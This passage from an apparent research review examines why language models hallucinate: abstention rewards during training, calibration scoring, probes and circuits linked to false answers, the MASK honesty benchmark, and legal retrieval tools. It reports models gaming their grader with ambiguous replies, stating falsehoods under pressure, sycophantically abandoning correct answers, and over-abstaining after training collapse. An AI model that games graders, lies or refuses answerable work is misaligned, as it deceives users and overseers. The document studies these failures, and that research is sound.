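4. In the first stage of training, only half of the questions use these rules. The other half use a binary reward, under which a group of wrong answers and abstentions has no effect.
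5. In the second stage, every question uses the rules in steps 2 and 3.

When Gao and colleagues left the binary half out of the first-stage mixture, Llama abstained from 50% of the questions and got only 36% right. When they used the binary reward for the whole first stage, Llama stopped abstaining and never started again, since the second stage had no abstentions to reward. KARL also failed on easy training questions. If the model can usually answer correctly, nearly every group contains a correct response, so KARL penalises abstention almost every time.

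KARL still rewards a fair amount of guessing. If at least one of eight responses to a question is correct, KARL treats the question as answerable and scores abstaining no better than a wrong answer. Going by the raw scores, and assuming the other seven responses are all attempts, answering beats abstaining once the chance of being right exceeds about 20%, compared with 50% under the three-valued reward. KARL's higher accuracy therefore comes partly from a lower threshold for answering.

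Whether the three-valued reward made the models too cautious depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. On the reliability score that Gao and colleagues use, KARL does better for both models. If each wrong answer instead cancels one correct answer, as it does in the three-valued reward, KARL still does better for Llama, by 26.0 to 23.4. But for Qwen, the model trained with the three-valued reward does better, by 6.8 to 2.1, while abstaining from 83% of questions.

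### How hard questions can silence easy ones

A penalty for errors can also make a model abstain from questions it can answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. They chose the mixture so that answering everything would lose points on average. On 500 held-out easier questions, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time.

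Che and colleagues then removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three paired runs. The penalties on hard questions had therefore stopped the model from answering easy ones. Their explanation is that the decision to answer depends on parameters that all questions share, so lowering the probability of answering one question lowers it for others.

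Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but it does little to pull the model back once the model almost always abstains. If $a$ is the probability of answering, the effects of the reward and this penalty are both proportional to $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when $a$ is one half and about 0.001 when $a$ is 0.001. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way, abstained for roughly 6,000 steps and then largely recovered.

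These experiments show that the failure can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often it would happen in practice. Che and colleagues designed the training mixture to cause it, and their models had to decide with the first token whether to answer or refuse. Che and colleagues suggest that Wei and colleagues avoided the failure because a model with retrieved documents may gain points on average by answering everything.

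An overly strict grader can also make abstaining score better than answering. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based grader, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the CRAG questions and got none right. One CRAG question is how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The reference answer is a sentence explaining that she never has, so a rule that compares wording could easily reject the correct answer "0". If correct answers often score −1, abstaining becomes the best policy even for a model that could answer correctly.

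### Varying the reward for abstaining

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $r$, answering pays when $p-(1-p)>r$, where $p$ is the chance of being right. This simplifies to

$$p>\frac{1+r}{2}.$$

Each abstention reward therefore corresponds to a confidence target. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method by Wu and colleagues in which the user states a risk level $t$ and the abstention reward is $2t-1$, which makes the break-even confidence $t$.

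In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried four values of $r$ on two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B. They took four-option questions from medical entrance exams and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Each cell gives the percentages of correct, wrong and abstaining responses.

| Abstention reward | Break-even chance of being right | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
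|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the trend is far too large to be chance. In the top row, neither model abstained. This is as expected, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining never scores better than guessing.

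The two models reacted very differently to the same rewards, so a reward that suits one model can make another stop answering. Che and colleagues' condition for collapse, that answering everything scores worse than abstaining, fits this difference well. Without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right, which is below the break-even point in the last two rows, where it mostly or entirely stopped answering. Qwen got 67.5% right, above all four break-even points, though only just above the last.

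Wei and colleagues found a similar but weaker trend with Llama on CRAG. As they raised the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 and then to 0.5, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then to 15.8%. Correct answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% and then to 50.5%.

On open-ended mathematics problems, training with the reward alone did not teach Granite to abstain. Before training, it abstained on 0.03% of problems, so only about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention to reward. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it to say "I don't know" on problems it had got wrong. After that, abstention rose from 5.4% when the reward for abstaining was −0.95 to 96.1% when it was 0. However, the fine-tuning made Granite much worse at solving the problems. It had originally solved about half of them, and it never solved more than a third in any of these runs.

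GRPO can also undermine high confidence targets. Suppose a wrong answer scores −9, an abstention scores 0 and only one response in a group of eight attempts an answer. That response's advantage is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. Che and colleagues show that when attempts are this rare, the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, rather than the 90% the developer intended.

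Training with a single fixed penalty also gives a model a single level of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for this, including one that trains a separate model for every penalty, and proposes training one model on stated confidence targets instead. For models that use a search engine, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a reward for abstaining that is higher when the model is less likely to find the answer. A deduction from this reward discourages the model from abstaining too often.

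### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can also let the model answer every question and reward it for reporting how likely the answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after each answer. With $c=1$ for a correct answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. A correct answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

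$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right]-(1-p)q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when $q=p$ and reduces the reward otherwise, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then $p^2$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, the model earns 0.36 on average by reporting 60% and 0.20 by claiming certainty. If it guesses a birthday blindly, it loses about 0.99 points on average by claiming certainty and practically nothing by reporting 1/365.

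Some scoring rules that reward honest forecasts would not work here. Suppose Damani and colleagues had scored confidence with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported honestly, would then earn $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0, so the model could earn more by avoiding the right answer.

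They trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The last two columns are averages over six other question sets.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
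| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the Brier term almost eliminated miscalibration on HotpotQA, with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, binary training made calibration worse than before training, while the Brier term roughly halved the calibration error from before training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because Damani and colleagues asked the model with binary training to state its confidence only when they tested it, so it had never practised doing so.

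The Brier term didn't reduce the number of wrong answers. Both trained models got about 37 or 38% of the HotpotQA questions wrong. Wei and colleagues object that a perfectly calibrated model that always answers will still hallucinate when it doesn't know the answer. Their objection holds only if the developer hides the model's confidence from the user, because an answer labeled as a guess isn't a hallucination.

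A developer could also withhold every answer below a chosen confidence. Che and colleagues recommend this because training then includes no option to abstain, which could otherwise come to dominate the model's responses. But it depends on confidence being higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and a low calibration error doesn't guarantee that. On HotpotQA, a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Withholding low-confidence answers would therefore remove many correct ones too.

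### Beyond short factual questions

The evidence that binary rewards cause guessing is strong for small models answering short questions. Two teams used different training questions, and each found a large change in both models. Wei and colleagues also used the three-valued reward on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, where the average share of wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%. But they report no binary run for that model, so the size of the reward's effect is less clear.

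None of these experiments can show which rewards the leading companies use. A company might already penalise wrong answers, or questions of this kind might be such a small part of its training that the choice of reward hardly matters.

The training transferred unevenly to new kinds of questions. Wei and colleagues' models, trained on CRAG, abstained more on three other sets of factual questions. In Gao and colleagues' tests, however, Llama's accuracy on biomedical questions was 17 points lower after training with the three-valued reward. On a collection of reasoning tasks, its abstention rate rose from 2.1% to 28.1% and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. The model seems to have learned to abstain more in general, as well as to recognize some of its limits.

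Long answers pose a different difficulty. If a biography contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, it has only a 36% chance of being free of errors. Under a grader that gives +1 for a perfect biography and −1 for one with any error, the model should refuse to write it, even though on average 19 of the 20 claims would be right. Scoring each claim separately would avoid this but requires a grader that can check them all. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their reward, which classes each response only as correct, wrong or abstaining, is less suited to long answers.

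In these experiments the grader also had a reference answer, so it rarely accepted a wrong answer as correct. Suppose instead that the grader accepts a convincing falsehood 60% of the time. If an answer gains one point when accepted and loses one when the grader detects an error, the falsehood earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. The penalty would have to exceed 1.5 points for abstaining to score better, or 19 points if the grader accepted the falsehood 95% of the time. Penalties that large would also discourage many true answers.

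Gao and colleagues saw a model exploit its grader even with reference answers available. When the grader was a language model that sorted responses into correct, wrong and abstaining, training produced ambiguous responses. The grader could count these as correct if they included the right answer and as abstaining if they didn't, so they escaped the penalty for wrong answers. They stopped this by identifying abstentions by fixed phrases such as "I don't know" before the grader judged the rest.

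### A reward swap for invented citations

These experiments all concern rewarded guessing, so they don't show whether training with a grader that can't check references leads a model to invent them. Naboulsi's citation study compared stages of training, so it couldn't isolate the effect of the reward either. To test this, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same questions with the same scoring rule, varying only whether the grader looks up each reference.

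| Response | Score without look-up | Score with look-up |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant citation that exists | 1 | 1 |
| A plausible citation that doesn't exist | 1 | −1 |
| An admission that the model can't find a source | 0 | 0 |

Each answer should contain at most one citation, so that neither run rewards the model for citing more often. The prompt should tell the model that it may decline, and the starting model should sometimes do so, because otherwise there would be no abstentions to reinforce. The questions could cover well-known works, obscure works and things that don't exist, following Naboulsi's division.

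If training without look-up increased invented citations and training with look-up reduced them, the reward would be a cause. If invented citations rose equally in both runs, a shared cause would be more likely, such as poor recall or a learned habit of supplying whatever the user requests. A drop after training with look-up could also mean that the model had stopped citing papers, so the experimenters should check that it still cites well-known ones correctly.

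A third run that shuffled the look-up results among the answers would help. The model would lose as many points for citing, but regardless of whether the citations were real. If fabrication fell just as much in this run, the penalties would merely have discouraged citing.

The look-up must also be accurate. If the database lacks many real but obscure papers, the model will lose points for true citations and may stop citing, much as Wei and colleagues' model stopped answering under the strict grader. The final count should use a different method from the training grader, ideally checking by hand, since the model may have learned which made-up citations the look-up misses.

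This would show what such a reward can do, but released models may have learned to fabricate in some other way. Olmo 3's preference data are public, so researchers could look up the references in the preferred answers, remove every pair whose preferred answer cites an invented work, and repeat the DPO stage. For comparison, they would also repeat it after removing the same number of pairs whose preferred answers cite only real works. If removing the pairs with invented references reduced fabrication more, the preference for those answers would be part of why Olmo 3 invents references.

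## What a model's internal states show about its false answers

A penalty for wrong answers can teach a model to abstain selectively only if something inside the model distinguishes the questions it can answer from the ones it can't. Without such a signal, the model can only become more cautious about everything. The signal would also help explain errors that models already make. If a model's internal states indicate that the birthday it is about to give for someone is probably false, not knowing the right date can't fully explain why it gives one instead of saying "I don't know".

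Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token the model processes. Researchers can record activations in open models and compare those for true answers with those for false ones.

### How a linear probe works

To build a probe, researchers ask a model many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and save the activations $h$ from one layer at one token. They then fit a formula that predicts the mark:

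$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and leave the language model unchanged. A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, so it can't do much computation of its own. The researchers then test the probe on new questions.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. An AUROC of 0.85 doesn't mean that the probe labels 85% of answers correctly. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and a developer sets the cut-off to withhold 80% of the wrong answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, this also withholds about 27% of the right ones. With an AUROC of 0.56, it withholds about 73% of them, hardly better than the 80% that would be lost by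 withholding answers at random.

A probe's high AUROC shows that the activations contain information related to correctness, but the probe may be detecting something correlated with correctness instead. For example, models make more errors about obscure people, so a probe that detects obscurity will predict errors. A model could still use that information to abstain more sensibly, but this wouldn't mean that it had identified any particular statement as false. Probes can also fit meaningless labels. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes reached high accuracy on random control tasks.

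Even if a model's activations contain information about whether an answer is correct, that information may not affect the answer. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a study of neurons associated with invented references, explains how such a test works. If the neurons contribute to the errors, suppressing them should reduce hallucination and amplifying them should increase it, while suppressing randomly chosen neurons should do neither.

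The direction in a model's activations that best predicts errors may be a poor way to control them. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) changed the activations of Qwen2.5 7B along the difference between the average activations for hallucinated and correct answers, and the model's answers shifted steadily in both directions. Changes along a probe's weights had a weaker, irregular effect. This was a pilot with one model and one dataset.

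### Signals of truthfulness in hidden states

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) probed four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets. The signal was strongest at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUROCs for the chat version of Mistral 7B on trivia, common-sense reasoning and mathematics.

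| Way of detecting errors | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the answer tokens | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The third row matters most for abstention. Before the model writes a word, its activations carry some information about whether it will answer correctly. The model's own judgement of its answers is less reliable than the best probe, so some of that information doesn't reach its output. But the comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question.

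These signals don't seem to form one general indicator of truth. Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset usually beat chance on the others but rarely did better than the token scores. Most of the exceptions were between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions.

The researchers also had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. This raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried, and by 30 to 40 percentage points on some questions that the model usually got wrong. Part of that larger gain comes from how they grouped the questions, because when a model's most common answer is wrong, even a random choice among its answers will sometimes do better. The overall improvement is more convincing, and it suggests that some errors occur even though the model can produce the right answer and its activations help to identify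 it.

Orgad and colleagues suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override those favouring truth, though their experiments don't test this explanation. The experiments show that ignorance can't account for all the errors, but they don't identify which part of training caused the rest.

### The circuit for familiar names

Changing activations gives better evidence of what a model uses. In 2025, Anthropic traced part of the process that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, answers a question or declines. Its researchers worked with features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. They proposed the following mechanism:

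1. Any prompt in the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. Declining is therefore the default.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the push to decline.
3. If the name is familiar, features for that person activate "known answer" features, which suppress the other two groups.
4. With the default switched off, the features that favour giving an answer prevail.

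When researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it said it couldn't find a record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered basketball. They then activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport.

The same circuit can also fail when researchers don't intervene. Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, but when asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because Karpathy's name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

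No incentive is operating when Haiku gives the false title, because its weights are fixed and nobody is grading the answer. The circuit responds to how familiar the person's name is, which is a poor guide to whether the model can name one of their papers.

Training may still have determined how familiar a name must be before the model answers. Binary grading would tend to lower that threshold, and a penalty for wrong answers would raise it. A lower threshold would fit the experiments in which binary training almost eliminated abstention. But those experiments didn't examine any circuit, and Anthropic didn't compare versions of Haiku trained with different rewards.

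Fine-tuning seems to have made Haiku decline by default. Without the chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Evidence from another model suggests that name recognition predates fine-tuning. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in the activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B that indicate whether the model recognises a person or film. They found these directions in the base model, but changing the chat model's activations along them made it refuse questions about familiar names or invent answers about unfamiliar ones. Post-training apparently connected an existing signal to declining.

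A model can recognise a name and still have the wrong facts about it. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post, reports that in Arabic the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that the recognition mechanism still worked with this wrong fact. A better recognition threshold might stop a model from guessing about unfamiliar names, but it wouldn't catch misconceptions about things the model recognises.

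Anthropic's account is also incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features didn't make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than normal activity to have interesting effects. The published examples are ones where the method worked.

### Neurons linked to hallucination and compliance

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons that predict hallucination. They asked six models trivia questions ten times each and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer, then trained a linear probe on these measurements with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. They called the neurons that kept a positive weight, fewer than one in a thousand, H-Neurons.

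The table shows how often probes using these neurons, or the same number of random ones, correctly classified answers from three of the models. The last column covers questions about things that don't exist.

| Model | Neurons | TriviaQA | Biomedical | Non-existent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | H-Neurons | 78.4% | 75.5% | 91.1% |
| | Random | 61.7% | 59.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | H-Neurons | 83.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% |
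| | Random | 65.2% | 61.8% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | H-Neurons | 70.1% | 66.0% | 43.1% |
| | Random | 56.1% | 52.9% | 50.6% |

The H-Neurons usually did much better than random neurons. The one clear exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where they did worse on questions about non-existent things, which are the purest test of fabrication.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text in the prompt, abandon correct answers when challenged and assist with harmful requests. The researchers call this over-compliance, a tendency to put satisfying requests ahead of truth or safety. If they are right, inventing an answer and giving in to a user have a common cause. That would fit the explanation that models invent references because they obey requests for citations.

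The evidence for this is mixed. Compliance rose unevenly in some models, and in the smallest one sycophancy rose and then fell. The test with misleading text is also questionable because the benchmark counts following the supplied text as correct, so a model that follows it may be doing what the task requires.

To find out when H-Neurons arise, the researchers trained probes on the chat models and tested them on the corresponding base models. The probes still beat chance in all six base models, and on trivia their AUROC exceeded 0.86 for the Mistral models. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* likewise found almost equally strong signals in the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with average probe scores of 0.951 and 0.959.

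Gao and colleagues also ranked neurons by how little post-training changed their weights. An average rank of 0.5 would mean that H-Neurons changed as much as other neurons, and a higher one that they changed less. The average was about 0.97 for Mistral Small, but only somewhat above 0.58 for some other models. They conclude that H-Neurons originate in pretraining.

This is good evidence that the signal exists before post-training, but weaker evidence that the behaviour does. Post-training could leave these neurons unchanged and alter how later layers respond to them, much as it seems to have linked name recognition to declining to answer. Even if the behaviour starts in pretraining, an incentive could still be involved, because pretraining itself favours guessing over abstaining when the model doesn't know the answer.

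### Attempts to replicate H-Neurons

Studies from 2026 support the claim that activations predict errors, but cast doubt on the importance of particular neurons. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained probes in six domains for each of five models. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain, roughly a usable signal in the bell-curve example, and 0.563 across domains, which is almost no signal. However, the domains included judging the sentiment of financial news and finding security flaws in code. Wrong answers on those tasks are errors but hardly hallucinations, so the result is weaker evidence about whether the signal carries over from one kind of factual question to another.

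In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) predicted four models' errors on medical questions from activations recorded before the answer began, with AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.86. Yet 500 random neurons from the best layer predicted errors almost as well as the best selection. In BioMistral 7B, for example, the AUROC was 0.807 for the random neurons and 0.808 for the selected ones. Changing the selected neurons did not reliably reduce hallucination, and did no better than changing random ones.

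Cavus and colleagues repeated the H-Neurons method on Gemma 3 4B and reached an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia using nine of the model's 348,160 neurons. But across three datasets, 19 of the 22 neurons they examined were strongly correlated with neurons the method hadn't selected. The method's penalty for using many neurons tends to select one neuron arbitrarily from a correlated group. When they used a penalty that spreads weight across the group instead, at most a quarter of the original neurons remained among the top-ranked ones.

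Cavus and colleagues also suppressed the nine neurons, and accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%. The researchers treat this as confirmation that the nine neurons have a causal effect, but it doesn't show that the neurons cause hallucination. If they did, suppressing them should reduce false answers. The grader also counted refusals as incorrect, so if suppression made the model abstain more, its accuracy could have fallen even while it made fewer false statements.

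The evidence is much better for a widely distributed signal than for a small set of neurons that produces false answers. This is still encouraging for abstention training, which can adjust the whole network and doesn't depend on finding specific neurons.

### Neutral questions and questions under pressure

Researchers can also look for knowledge a model has but doesn't use, without examining its internal states, by asking about the same fact in different situations. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with about 1,500 test cases, each pairing a neutral question with a prompt that pressures the model to say something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure prompt, which include asking for invented statistics, continuing a draft that contains falsehoods and defending an earlier false statement.

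In the benchmark, the model answers the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, also answers two related questions. If the answers agree, the benchmark treats them as the model's belief $B$. It then compares $B$ with the truth and with $S$, the statement the model makes under pressure. An answer is inaccurate if $B$ is false. It counts as a lie if $S$ differs from $B$, whether or not $B$ is true. Evasive answers and cases without a consistent belief don't count as lies.

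An accuracy score would not distinguish between two different failures. Suppose one model gives a false poverty rate whether it is asked neutrally or under pressure, while another gives the right rate when asked neutrally and a false one under pressure. Teaching the first model the right rate could fix its answer, but the second already gives that rate without pressure.

Among ten models from 2024 and early 2025 that Ren and colleagues highlight, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The lower honesty may partly come from the scoring, because a model can count as lying only if it gives consistent answers to neutral questions, and larger models did so more often. The negative correlation is therefore weak evidence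 that scale itself makes models dishonest.

Calling these answers lies also goes beyond what the benchmark measures. The intent to mislead is written into the scenarios, and the benchmark doesn't check whether the model has it. Many prompts assign a role or directly request false material, so a model may just be following instructions. Adding an instruction to be honest raised honesty by 12.2 percentage points for Llama 2 7B. However, when Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers without the pressure, its admissions of lying matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. This supports the claim that a contradiction exists, but it doesn't show that training rewarded the false statement, since a lie isn't necessarily a rewarded error.

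The benchmark also leaves out many ordinary hallucinations. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, and MASK would record no consistent belief and no lie. A model could therefore get a perfect honesty score even if it made up a different birthday each time it was asked.

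## Which false outputs the methods for reducing hallucination reach

Whether a method for reducing hallucination works depends on why the model gave the false answer. Supplying the right facts can help a model that never learned them, but it is unlikely to help a model that states them when asked neutrally and abandons them under pressure.

### Retrieval and missing knowledge

Retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval, searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. This directly addresses mistakes that come from missing or poorly stored facts, because an obscure person's birthday is as easy to copy from a page as Einstein's.

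In *Hallucination-Free?*, the best-known test of commercial retrieval products, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 legal questions to three research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and to GPT-4 without retrieval. They marked the answers by hand and counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4's rate was 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

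Part of the improvement came from giving fewer complete answers. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, gave incomplete responses to more than 60% of the questions and accurate ones to 19%. Its direct answers were wrong nearly as often as they were right. GPT-4 was also prompted not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably raised its hallucination rate.

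The tools display the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could suggest why each hallucination occurred. For each tool, the table gives the share of hallucinated responses to which each cause contributed. Several causes can contribute to the same response.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
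| The source didn't apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly about the sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A better search would help with the first row, but most of Westlaw's hallucinated responses involved bad reasoning about the sources. In one, the tool claimed that the Supreme Court had treated collateral as a return of part of a fraudulent loan, when the court had held the opposite. Retrieving more text wouldn't necessarily prevent this, and Mohsin and colleagues argue that its benefit is limited, partly because irrelevant passages distract the model.

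These results date from March to May 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the study appears to cover older versions of the products. More recent results are better but use a different measure. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three other legal products and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 research questions. All four scored within four points of one another and were more accurate than the lawyers, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Accuracy made up only half of the overall score, so that score can't be compared with the earlier hallucination rates.

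A model can also use search to check a finished document. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into 1,300 short legal excerpts and asked models to find them. GPT-5, working in several steps, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, was 55.0%. If both figures cover the same cases, about 41% of its warnings were correct.

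Confirming that a cited case exists doesn't show that it supports the claim it's cited for. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it doesn't support.

### When the right source is missing

Retrieval doesn't by itself teach a model what to do when the search fails. Demir tested this with CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions about American court opinions. Each question gives a passage that cites a case and asks which of five holdings (the legal points that courts decided) the passage cites it for. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

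Six language models picked a holding in 38 to 86% of those 1,670 questions, even though the honest answer was on the list. Training that never rewards abstention could produce this behaviour, but the experiment didn't vary the training. Most of the models were small or cheap, and they ran with little or no reasoning, so more capable ones might abstain more reliably.

Demir also tried four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The most cautious was Jev, which the company TypeSafe trains to make its probabilities match actual outcomes. Jev picked a holding in 30% of the questions that had no correct one. But it also chose "none of these" in 26% of the questions that did have one, compared with less than 8% for each of the ordinary language models. Another decision model picked a holding in 61% of the questions without a correct one, so returning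 probabilities doesn't by itself make a model cautious.

### Consistency checks

A consistency check asks a model the same question several times and withholds the answer if the samples disagree. If the model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, two independent samples agree with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2.$$

If a model guesses birthdays at random from 365 days, the chance that two independent guesses match is 1/365, or about 0.3%. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different answers about Kalai's birthday, so even a simple check for matching answers would have caught them. This check works on scattered guesses whether or not training rewarded them.

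If a model gives the same pleasing false answer nine times in ten, two samples agree on it $0.9^2=81\%$ of the time. If the developer takes five samples and accepts the majority answer, the false answer passes more than 99% of the time. Requiring all five to agree reduces this to 59%, but also rejects 41% of true answers that the model gives equally often. The check measures only how consistently the model gives an answer, and a model can give a false answer as consistently as a true one.

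Rewarded falsehoods are likely to be stable across samples, because training moves probability towards whatever scores well. Some mistakes are fairly stable too. When DeepSeek-V3 counted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, it gave only two different answers in ten attempts. If a model only ever gives two answers, two samples will agree at least half the time. Training can also make a guess more stable. If sharpening puts half of the probability on one wrong birthday, the chance that two samples agree rises from 0.3% to at least 25%.

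Using a second model to check the first helps only if the two make different errors. In one of Demir's questions, all six language models chose the same wrong holding, while three of the four decision models chose "none of these". When an answer from the most accurate language model was accepted only if a decision model agreed, the number of wrong citations fell by half, but someone then had to review the cases where the two disagreed.

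For sycophancy, varying the prompt would make more sense than sampling the same one repeatedly. A model may name India every time a user objects to China, so repeated samples would not reveal a problem. Asking again without the objection would reveal it, much as the MASK benchmark compares answers to neutral questions with answers given under pressure. A falsehood that the model gives under every prompt would still go undetected. A probe on the model's activations might detect it, although probes trained on one kind of question often do badly on others.

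### Rewards that check facts

A developer can also change the incentive by having the grader look up facts during training. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* with two Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each training prompt, they saved up to ten relevant web pages. A larger model compared each response with passages from those pages and gave a reward of 0 if it found a contradiction and 1 if it found none.

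"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it scores 1, the same as a correct answer. If a model's answer is right with probability $p$, answering scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores 1. A model that maximized only this reward would therefore abstain whenever $p$ was below 1. The three-valued reward in TruthRL instead scores abstaining below a correct answer.

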